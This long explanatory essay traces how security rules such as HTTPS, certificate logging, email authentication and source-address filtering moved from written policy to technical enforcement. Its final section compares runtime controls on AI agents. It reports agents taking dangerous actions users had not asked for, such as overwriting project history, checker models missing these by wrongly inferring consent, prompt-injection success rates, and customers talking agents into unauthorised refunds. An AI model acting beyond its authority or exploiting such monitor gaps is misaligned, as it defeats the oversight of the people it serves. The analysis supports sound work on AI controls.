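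Google introduced the prompt gradually, offering it as an option in 2022, testing it as a default on a small percentage of users, and turning it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection. Thompson and colleagues also describe contacting the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that by the time everyone got the prompt, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Chrome exempts home routers and other local devices, which cannot easily get certificates because thousands of networks use the same local addresses.

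The same prompt would have been intolerable in 2017, especially in countries where HTTPS was less common. Felt and colleagues found that the median Firefox user in Japan loaded only 37% of pages over HTTPS, against 67% in the United States. They pointed out that more HTTPS in East Asia would let browser makers act more aggressively against HTTP everywhere.

HTTPS has reached the default stage 31 years after a working tool existed, but not the refused stage, because users can still click through the prompt.

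### DigiNotar and public logs

Encryption does little good if an attacker can get a certificate for somebody else's site. A browser accepts certificates from any *certificate authority*, or issuer, on its trusted list. A single careless authority therefore endangers every site, including those that bought their certificates from other authorities.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to create more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but told neither the browser makers nor the public. The attack came to light in August because Google had built a list into Chrome of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists,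 and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

Later that year the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements for how authorities must verify applicants. Auditors check compliance, but auditors had also certified DigiNotar before it was compromised. *Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) connects such compromises to a series of new technical controls, including Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that nobody can edit without detection.

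Chrome handles a certificate as follows:

1. Before issuing the certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry. The authority puts the timestamps inside the certificate.
3. When a user visits the site, the server sends the certificate to Chrome, which checks that it names the right site, has not expired and comes from a trusted authority.
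4. Chrome compares the timestamps with its own list of recognised logs. A certificate that lasts 180 days or less needs timestamps from two logs, and a longer one needs three. At least two different organisations must run the logs.
5. If the timestamps fall short, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page error.

These numbers come from Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. Under that policy, a 90-day certificate with timestamps from two logs run by the same company fails just like one with no timestamps. An authority that issues an unlogged certificate has not broken Google's rules for authorities, but the certificate doesn't work in Chrome.

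Chrome checks only that a certificate has been logged, so an attacker who tricks an authority into issuing a false certificate can have it logged, and Chrome will accept it. The site's real owner can then find the certificate in the public log and demand that the authority revoke it. Chrome enforces disclosure, but someone still has to look at the log to catch the fraud. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule when its list of logs is more than 70 days old, so that an outdated browser does not reject certificates from newer logs. This exception conflicts with Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access.

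Google introduced the rule in steps, listed in its *Certificate Transparency*. From January 2015, the rule covered a premium type of certificate, which lost its special status in Chrome if unlogged. Google extended it to all new Symantec certificates in June 2016, and to every certificate issued after April 30, 2018. Google had announced the last step in October 2016 and planned it for October 2017, but Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, announced a new timeline that would better support other browsers. Chrome 68 began enforcing the full rule on July 24, 2018, according to the US government's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*.

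Certificate logging went from an announced rule for all certificate authorities to the refusal of unlogged certificates in less than two years, while HTTPS took decades to become a default. The main difference is probably the number of organisations that had to act. Millions of site owners had to adopt HTTPS, but only the authorities had to log certificates, so most site owners did not have to do anything. Nearly all the authorities had promised to log by the deadline.

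### Removing an authority

The logs also gave browser makers evidence against the authorities. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission, and it made Symantec log every certificate. In January 2017 a researcher searching the logs found more improper certificates. Google eventually put the number at 30,000 or more over several years, which Symantec called exaggerated. Chrome began rejecting Symantec's older certificates with version 66 in April 2018, as 9to5Google reported, and rejected the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google gave site owners more than a year to switch because so many depended on Symantec.

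Browser makers can act much faster against a smaller authority. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had created eight signing keys with so little randomness that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block, which reached Chrome users without an update or a restart. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. Many programs outside the browsers could not receive a block automatically and stayed exposed until their users installed an update.

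Chrome next stopped trusting new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root, the key at the top of its chain of trust. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* sets the cut-off at November 16 and applies it to each certificate's earliest log timestamp. Authorities have backdated certificates to get around deadlines, but they cannot backdate a timestamp from an independent log. eMudhra has decided to leave the certificate business.

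### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Certificate authorities must revoke faulty certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says that authorities and their customers have not always been ready to replace certificates that quickly, and that browsers cannot reliably tell which certificates have been revoked. Every browser checks the expiry date, so a shorter lifetime makes a faulty certificate stop working sooner, even if the authority fails to revoke it.

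Certificate authorities at first resisted shorter certificate lifetimes. A 2019 proposal to limit certificates to about a year won the votes of all seven browser makers and other software companies, but failed because authorities opposed it by 20 to 11, as CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records. A few months later, Apple acted without the Forum's agreement and announced that its devices would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, as *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days*, from the authority SSL.com, reports. The limit applied to certificates issued from September 1, 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*.

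In 2025 Apple proposed a much lower limit of 47 days on certificate lifetimes. The certificate authorities voted 25 to 0 in favour, with five abstentions. At least six that had rejected a one-year limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now accepted 47 days. Two changes since 2019 probably contributed. Automatic renewal had become common, and Apple had shown that winning a vote against the browser makers achieved little.

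The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Let's Encrypt will shorten its certificates' lifetimes sooner, to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026).

TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, thought that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up HTTPS. It reasoned that Chrome's label for an HTTP site looked milder than its error for an expired certificate, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, which quotes TWCA's statement. Chrome's new permission prompt makes dropping HTTPS less attractive.

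### Bulk email

Email's design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. By 2012 a domain's owner could publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, sign each message, and tell receiving mail providers what to do with messages that failed both checks. In this last instruction, called a DMARC policy, the owner can ask providers to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious, or reject it.

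In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to publish the strictest policy, rejection, within a year. About three quarters of the agencies' domains had done so by the deadline, according to an industry count. The order protected people from forged government mail but applied only to civilian agencies.

Google and Yahoo reached far more senders than the federal rule did. From February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses had to use both authentication methods and publish a DMARC policy. Google first delayed some messages that failed, then began rejecting a portion of them in April 2024. It later reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. Google's rule is weaker than the federal one, though, because senders can comply while asking receivers in their policy to do nothing about messages that fail.

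Mail providers had reason to be cautious. In April 2014 Yahoo told other providers to reject any message that claimed to come from a Yahoo address but failed the checks. This stopped many forgeries but broke mailing lists, which resend members' messages from their own servers and so make them look forged.

### Cloud storage and rules written as code

Amazon's storage service, which opened in 2006, kept files private unless the customer shared them. Customers often shared them by mistake. In June 2017, a researcher found records on nearly 200 million American voters that a Republican data company had left open to anyone with the address. Amazon emailed customers about their public files that summer and in November 2018 added a switch that blocks all public access. It turned the switch on for new storage areas in April 2023. Existing areas kept their settings, and customers can still turn the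 switch off to publish files, so this control is a default.

People made these mistakes partly because cloud permissions are small programs. In 2011 Amazon released a system in which customers write rules for who may do what, to which files and under what conditions. The system refuses any request that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids something overrides any rule that allows it. If one rule lets a backup program read the invoices and another forbids all access from outside the office network, the program can read the invoices from the office but not from elsewhere. It cannot delete them from anywhere, because no rule allows deletion. When dozens of rules overlap, it is hard to tell by reading them whether a stranger can get in. Amazon therefore built a tool that translates the rules into logic and can prove whether any request from the public would succeed.

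Writing rules this way separates them from the software they govern. An industry standard proposed this separation in 2003, with one component making each decision and another enforcing it. Open Policy Agent, which the company Styra began in 2016, made the deciding component available to any program. It is a *policy engine*, software that checks a proposed action against a set of formal rules and returns allow or deny. Companies used it, for instance, to block changes to their cloud systems that would have exposed a database.

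A tool call fits the same format, with the agent in place of the user or program. In 2023 Amazon published Cedar, a language for writing such rules, and in December 2025 it announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against rules written in Cedar. Like the storage system, the service will enforce a rule even if it is badly written.

### The dates and the costs

| Stage | HTTPS | Certificate logging | Bulk email authentication | Closed cloud storage |
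|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2004 for card numbers, 2015 for US federal sites | October 2016 for all certificates | 2017 for US agencies, 2023 for bulk senders | 2017 at the latest |
| Enforceable | 1995 | 2015 at the latest | 2012 | November 2018, as one switch |
| Required | End of 2016 for US federal sites, without fines | April 2018 | October 2018 for US agencies, without fines; February 2024 for bulk senders | Not generally |
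| Default | October 2026 in Chrome | April 2018 at nearly all authorities | Varies by mail service | April 2023 for new Amazon storage |
| Refused | Not reached | July 2018 in Chrome | From April 2024 at Gmail, in steps | Not reached |

Gatekeepers sometimes enforce a rule before compliance is easy. On December 3, 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Google said that moving to quantum-resistant cryptography had become more urgent. Affected site owners have 102 days to get new certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

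Organisations that miss such deadlines have not necessarily been careless. When Chrome began requiring certificates to be logged, staff at US agencies got connection errors on internal federal sites whose certificates were not in any log. Logging a certificate publishes the server's name, which can reveal an unannounced product or the layout of an internal network. Google rejected proposals to hide these names because attackers could hide names too. Organisations can exempt their own computers from the check, but this only helps if they manage every computer that visits the site.

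A few companies are also making rules for everyone else. Four browser makers voted on the 47-day limit, but the millions of site owners who must now automate their renewals had no vote. Google, one of the four, runs a certificate authority and some of the logs as well as the leading browser. The Forum does publish its votes, and browser makers announce most removals on public mailing lists. Still, neither an authority that loses the browser makers' trust nor its customers have much recourse.

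Governments have sometimes tried to limit this power. After the DigiNotar attack, the Dutch government asked Mozilla to keep trusting the part of the company that served the Dutch state. Mozilla agreed, but reversed this within days when it became clear that the intruder might have reached those systems too. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that obliges browsers to recognise certificates from authorities approved by its member states. Hundreds of security researchers had objected that a browser maker might then be unable to remove an authority that had been breached, as DigiNotar was. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures if they have substantiated concerns about a breach.

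## Rules that stalled or were reversed

Chrome can enforce encryption because a browser can tell whether its own connection is encrypted, and because Google benefits when people trust the web. Many other security rules were clearly written and had working tools, but nobody had both the means and a reason to enforce them. A few had an enforcer but later lost it.

### Forged source addresses

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries its sender's address, like the return address on an envelope. The sending computer fills in this address and can enter a false one. Attackers exploit this to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to public servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

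Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, urged all internet providers to stop such packets where they start. Network engineers know the document as BCP 38, for "best current practice". A provider knows which addresses each customer uses, so the router that connects the customer has to make only one comparison. In the document's example, the customer's addresses run from 204.69.207.0 to 204.69.207.255:

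- If the packet's source address is in this range, forward it.
- If it is anything else, drop it.

A packet with the source address 204.69.207.14 gets through, but one with 12.0.0.5 does not. The customer can still forge a neighbour's address within the range, but the victim then at least knows which network to complain to.

The rule that networks should drop packets with forged source addresses is one of the easiest security rules for a machine to apply, but only a network close to the sender can apply it with confidence. After a packet has crossed several networks, a router usually can't tell whether its source address is genuine. The victim's own provider therefore can't solve the problem, and there is no obvious intermediary that could block forged packets.

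The Spoofer project, now run by the research centre CAIDA in San Diego, has measured filtering since 2005. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with forged source addresses to the project's servers. If a packet arrives, no network along the way filtered it. Most home routers overwrite the source address, which hides whether the provider filters, so the table covers only tests run without such a router. A block is 256 neighbouring addresses.

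| | First week of May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocks that let forged packets out | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15% |
| Networks with at least one such block | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26% |

The first two columns come from *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. The last column is calculated from the counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*. Volunteers are not a random sample, and the second row also depends on how many blocks they test in each network, since one open block is enough for the network to count. The first row doesn't depend on that number, and it has hardly changed since 2019.

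Spoofer's results may understate the problem. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified networks that passed on packets with impossible source addresses. Of those that Spoofer had also tested, about 63% had a clean result. Such a network may filter its own customers' traffic but not the traffic it carries for other networks, or it may filter only in some places.

Luckie and colleagues blame incentives. A provider that filters pays for the staff time and risks cutting off a customer if its list of addresses is wrong, while the benefit goes to people on other networks. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) give the same explanation in *SAVing the Internet*.

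Private emails and public reports did not overcome this. The Spoofer team sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed its test, and the rate of repairs did not drop when the emails stopped. Public reports worked better. After the team began posting them monthly to network operators' mailing lists in April 2018, repairs rose from about 11 to about 21 a month. Even so, the team found almost 13 open blocks with no sign of repair for every one that was repaired.

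Public promises to filter also did little. Hundreds of network operators have joined an industry initiative called MANRS, and most of its members in 2019 had publicly committed to filtering. Luckie and colleagues found that 25% of members' networks let forged packets out in tests probably run by visitors, compared with 22% of networks in general. In tests that members probably ran on their own networks, the figure was 11%. The US National Science Foundation also encouraged universities applying for certain network grants to address filtering. This had no visible effect, but there were only 22 awards, so a modest effect would have been hard to see.

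Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. A network can also block packets that arrive from outside but claim to come from inside. This protects the network itself, so a self-interested provider should do it before filtering outgoing packets. Yet 67% of tested networks failed to do it somewhere, compared with 25% for outgoing packets. *Source Address Validation* (2023) suggests that operators overlooked incoming packets because the publicity was about attacks that use outgoing ones. So ignorance and inattention matter too, and they may be easier to fix than incentives. Luckie and colleagues argue that the remaining networks will probably filter only if equipment makers ship routers with the filter switched on. Operators often told the researchers they thought they were already filtering, when new equipment had opened a gap.

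Individual repairs can take years. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) lists a network called ACS-INTERNET that first failed the test in September 2016 and was still failing. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as repaired, nine and a half years after the first failure.

### Signed domain names

Similar incentives hinder DNSSEC, which also requires more parties to act. The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. In its original design, anyone who can insert a forged answer can send visitors to the wrong server. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers. The domain's owner signs its records, the registry one level up (.org in this example) publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the user's resolver, the server that looks up names, checks the signatures. The user gets no protection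 if any of the three fails to act.

Engineers published the first specification for DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to show that DNS answers are authentic, in 1997 and the current version in 2005. In August 2008, after Dan Kaminsky had shown a practical way to forge DNS answers, the White House told federal agencies to sign their domains by the end of 2009. Domains under .com could not fully use DNSSEC until 2011.

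DNSSEC adoption is still low. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), 36% of lookups had signature checking in 2025, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) reports 18% for the 1,000 most popular domains and 50–70% in some places. Even among domains with signed records, fewer than half had the necessary fingerprint at the registry.

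TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports an even lower figure, using data from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver. Between July and September 2026, 9.9% of queries to that resolver concerned signed domains, but only 0.57% were "validated end to end". The second figure understates protection, because Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures on every lookup and the figure seems to count only lookups where the user's side also asked for signatures. A better rough estimate multiplies the 36% of lookups with signature checking by the roughly 10% that concern signed domains. If the two are independent, DNSSEC protects about 4% of lookups.

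Domain owners gain little from signing, because HTTPS already protects against much of the danger. An impostor's server will usually lack a valid certificate for the site. Signing also adds a risk, because a mistake with the keys makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Many owners have to copy the fingerprint to the registry by hand, and again whenever they change keys. APNIC compares this to the state of website certificates before Let's Encrypt.

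Registries in several countries, including Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Sweden, have successfully automated the copying. The registry for .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, can't do so without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, by Sheng and Thomassen, now provides a common set of practices that could help win that approval, such as refusing an automatic update that would break the domain.

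Browser makers and certificate authorities have given domain owners a new reason to sign their domains. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), which passed without a vote against, requires authorities to check a signed domain's signatures before issuing a certificate for it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SMC014* (2025) extended this requirement to email certificates from March 2026. These checks stop attackers from using a forged DNS answer to obtain a certificate for a signed domain. But signing is still optional, so the share of signed domains may not rise much.

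### Software suppliers' attestations

The US government is the world's largest software customer, or close to it, so it can set conditions for its suppliers. It set new conditions after the SolarWinds break-in and withdrew them within five years.

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 called for federal agencies to buy software only from suppliers that developed it securely. A White House memo of September 2022 required suppliers to *attest* to this in a statement about their practices, signed by an executive. According to MeriTalk, the White House approved a common form in March 2024. Agencies had to collect it for critical software by that June and for other software by September. Suppliers declared, for example, that they built their software in a protected environment and used multi-factor login there.

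No machine checked these attestations, though a supplier that signed a false one risked a lawsuit. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered changes that would have made the attestations easier to verify by requiring suppliers, under standard contract terms, to back them up with evidence.

President Trump did not revoke this order on his first day, probably because the two administrations agreed on much of cybersecurity policy (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They disagreed on attestations, and on June 6, 2025, Trump removed the planned contract terms and validated attestations from the order (Latham & Watkins, 2025). The basic requirement lasted until January 23, 2026, when Vought (2026) withdrew the September 2022 memo and a 2023 companion in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies may still ask for attestations if their own risk assessments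 call for them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, gave several reasons. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it distracted agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) already contained the first complaint, in almost the same words.

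Cybersecurity Dive collected the replies. Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber policy official under Biden, said the form took about three hours to complete and made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that failed to do what it had promised. Allan Friedman, who had worked on software transparency for the government, pointed out that a common form helped agencies that lacked the staff to design their own, and spared suppliers from dealing with dozens of different ones. Industry groups had long complained that the form was vague. Ari Schwartz, of the law firm Venable, said some agencies added their own questions and others asked companies to vouch for products they had long since stopped supporting.

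Three hours is probably a poor measure of the burden. Filling in the form is quick, but an executive who might be sued will first want to know whether the statement is true of every product. James Lewis, another former official, thought fear of liability was the real burden. If he is right, the rule was burdensome partly because it made companies check. Vought was right that nobody had proved the form's value, but suppliers had been signing it for less than two years, which is hardly long enough to see an effect on software flaws. He gave no evidence in his memo that the replacement would do better. Schwartz warned that the replacement could increase the burden if agencies all took different approaches.

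The attestation was easy to reverse because it was based on White House memos, which a new administration can withdraw without Congress, and because it had not led to any technical control. The 2006 memo on laptop encryption had an equally weak legal basis, but most new Windows laptops would still encrypt their disks if it were withdrawn today.

Suppliers may soon face such duties anyway. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to meet security standards from December 2027 or face fines. Repealing it would require new legislation, which withdrawing a White House memo does not.

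### The seat-belt interlock

Governments can also lose public support for a rule by enforcing it too strictly. From August 1973, US regulators required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or an *interlock* that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Nearly all carmakers chose the interlock. This moved the rule "wear your seat belt" straight to the refused stage when most Americans did not wear seat belts.

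A sensor in the seat detected weight but couldn't tell a passenger from a dog or a bag of groceries, so drivers had to buckle in their groceries. Many fastened the belt permanently behind them or had a mechanic disconnect the device, and many complained to Congress. In October 1974, when the interlock had been in place for about fourteen months, Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks and limited any mandatory buzzer to eight seconds.

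The interlock increased seat belt use while it lasted. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, observed drivers in several cities and found nearly 60% wearing belts in cars with interlocks, against under 30% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. Only a minority of drivers disconnected the device, but complaints were enough to get the rule reversed. Most drivers encountered the interlock on the day they bought the car, whereas most people rarely see Chrome's prompt for unencrypted sites.

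By 1984 only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts. New York then became the first state to require them, with fines from January 1985, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same for adults. Belt use reached 58% in 1994 and 91% in 2024. The new laws regulated drivers instead of cars. A driver who forgot to buckle up could still drive, and once most people were used to belts, police could fine the few who never complied. Publicity campaigns and better reminders also helped. Around 2000, for example, Ford introduced a chime that kept returning for several minutes. Ford could do this voluntarily because Congress had restricted only what regulators could require.

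The seat belt interlock has partly returned. In 2012 Congress let regulators accept it as one way to meet a standard, though they still can't require it. In 2019 Chevrolet announced a setting for teenage drivers that keeps the car in park for up to 20 seconds if the driver isn't wearing a seat belt.

### Prompts that people approve

Permission prompts avoid that kind of revolt because users can always say yes, but if they say yes to everything, the prompts don't block anything.

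Before Microsoft released Windows Vista to consumers in January 2007, most people used Windows with full administrator rights, and every program they started had the same rights. Vista required the user's approval before a program could change the system. The screen went dark, and the user had to approve or cancel the change. These prompts were so frequent that Apple mocked them in a television advertisement. In 2008 Microsoft reported that users approved about 90% of the prompts, and it worried that people were answering out of habit.

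A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Most people who see the prompt have just started installing something, so they are right to approve it. Knowing whether they read the prompt would be more useful.

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether Android users noticed and understood app permissions. Android then listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. Felt's team surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only about 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The laboratory group was small, but the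 agreement between the two groups makes the 17% figure more believable. A minority of users did notice the permissions and understand them reasonably well.

In 2015, Android changed its design so that apps ask for a permission when they need it, and people can refuse, say, access to their location and still use the app. In a 2017 study by Bonné and colleagues, 157 people using the new prompts granted 84% of requests. They refused about one in six, which suggests that some people were making choices. The two studies measured different things, so we can't use them to measure how much the new design helped.

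Vista's prompts pushed software developers to stop demanding administrator rights that their programs didn't need. Annoyed customers complained to the developers, and according to Microsoft, the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from about 775,000 in August 2007 to about 168,000 a year later. A Microsoft manager said openly that annoying users had been the point. Windows 7 cut the number of prompts further in 2009. Vista's prompts were a weak check on malicious software but a fairly effective penalty for careless developers. This matters for AI agents because many agent products now ask users to approve actions.

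### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Some rules stall because breaking them has no consequences. In February 1994, after a *crawler* (a program that fetches web pages automatically) caused problems on his server, web developer Martijn Koster proposed that websites post a file called robots.txt. The file lists crawlers and the parts of the site they should not visit. For example, to keep out OpenAI's training crawler, a site's owner writes two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /".

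A crawler has to fetch robots.txt and choose to obey it. The internet's main standards body made robots.txt an official standard in September 2022 and included a warning that the file does not control access. A federal judge in New York took the same view in December 2025, in a publisher's case against OpenAI, and compared the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign.

The requests in robots.txt files worked tolerably well for almost thirty years because search engines got pages to index and sites got visitors in return. AI companies changed this, because their crawlers collect text to train models or answer questions and send back far fewer visitors. TollBit, which helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from the problem, so independent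 figures would be better.

Cloudflare could enforce the owners' wishes because requests to sites on its network, about a fifth of all websites, pass through its servers first. In July 2024 it gave customers a switch to block AI crawlers. On July 1, 2025, it began asking the owners of newly added sites whether to allow AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. When a crawler requests a page on a protected site, Cloudflare checks the crawler's stated name, IP address and behavior. If these point to a blocked crawler, Cloudflare returns an error instead of the page.

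A crawler can still use a false name. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser on sites that had blocked it. Perplexity disputed this. Catching disguised crawlers takes guesswork, and a mistake can block a real visitor. Existing customers also had to turn the block on themselves. Cloudflare also has a commercial motive for blocking crawlers, because it launched a scheme for charging them on the same day as the new default.

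### Which stalled rules moved later

The table shows how far each rule had got by December 2026. It leaves out permission prompts, which are a way of enforcing many rules.

| Rule | Written | Enforceable | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter forged source addresses | 2000 at the latest | 2000 at the latest | Still voluntary for most networks |
| Sign domain names | 2008, for US agencies | 2011 at the latest | Required of US agencies from the end of 2009, without fines; voluntary for most other domains |
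| Attest to secure software | 2021 | No technical control | Required from June 2024, optional since January 2026 |
| Wear a seat belt | Before 1973 | 1973 at the latest | Refused from 1973 to 1974, then required by state laws from December 1984 |
| Obey robots.txt | 1994 | July 2024, as one switch | Default for new Cloudflare sites since July 2025 |

Seat belt rules and crawler blocking moved furthest toward enforcement. State legislators found a milder way to enforce the belt rule and gave people time to form a habit. The robots.txt rule barely changed in three decades, but AI companies gave site owners a reason to want it enforced, and Cloudflare could sell them a way to enforce it. DNSSEC adoption has grown a little where registries took over the work from domain owners, much as Let's Encrypt did for certificates.

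Some rules stalled even though the tools to enforce them worked. Network engineers could already filter forged addresses in 2000, and large providers such as Comcast and AT&T have done so throughout their networks. The Orange Book's mandatory controls also worked, but only a few products had them, and few customers bought those products. In both cases, those who could enforce the rule had little to gain from doing so.

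These cases are few, and each is easy to explain in hindsight, but they suggest that a rule can stall for decades and then be adopted within a year or two once the incentives change. A stalled rule's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be adopted. Router makers could still turn on source address filtering in new equipment, as Luckie and colleagues proposed. But they would get the complaints if the filter cut off a customer's network, while most of the people it protected would be other companies' customers.

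## How runtime controls on AI agents work and what they cover

A company that checks its AI agent's actions protects itself, because it bears the loss when an action goes wrong, whereas a network that filters forged addresses protects other networks. The company can choose among several kinds of control, which use different information and fail in different ways.

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and write to customers. The shop has a written rule that a supervisor must approve any refund above $500. A customer writes that an expensive camera arrived broken. The agent asks to call the refund tool with an order number, an amount of 4,000 and the reason "arrived damaged".

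| Control | Information it uses | Effect on the $4,000 refund | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The conversation and anything the agent has looked up | The agent should ask a supervisor instead of calling the tool | The agent overlooks the rule, or the customer talks it into an exception |
| Second model as checker | The proposed call, the rule and part of the conversation | The checker should block the call | It mistakes something in the conversation for approval |
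| Human approval | A short description of the call | A supervisor approves or refuses | The supervisor approves out of habit |
| Policy engine | The caller's identity and the call's inputs | The engine blocks the call, because 4,000 is over the limit | The formal rule is wrong or leaves out a fact that matters |
| Sandbox | The files, programs and network connections the agent uses | None, if the agent may reach the payment system at all | It cannot tell a large refund from a small one |
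| Network gateway | The requests that pass through it | It blocks the call only if it also applies the refund rule | Some actions do not pass through it |

### A rule in the prompt, or a second model

When a rule is only in the prompt, the agent decides whether to follow it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in customer service, a car and a medical records system. With the rules only in the prompt, between 20% and 78% of tasks, depending on the test, included a violation that code could have prevented. Better models break fewer rules. On τ²-Bench, where a model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a company's policy, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are old, so current ones probably break fewer rules, but a shop still can't predict which refunds the agent will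 get wrong.

A second model can check the agent's proposals instead. Anthropic built such a checker, called auto mode, for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain injected instructions. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block.

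On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to it overwriting the project's history.

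A shop would find consent even harder to judge. A programmer has the authority to approve what Claude Code does to her own project, but a customer cannot approve his own refund. The shop's checker would need the refund rule as well as the conversation, and would have to ignore a customer who writes "your colleague already agreed to this". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a way to supply such rules, by turning an organisation's documents into prompts for the models that do the checking. It reports that this method reduced the risk from prompt injection.

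How much a checker adds depends on the agent behind it. Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the checker had almost nothing left to stop. It is easier to see the effect in OpenAI's competing product, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these figures.)

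### How often people approve

The shop's rule requires human approval for a $4,000 refund, but approval works as a control only if the supervisor thinks about the request. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August they accepted 97%. As with Windows Vista's prompts, a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan only because they would rather do the work differently, but they at least seem to read it.

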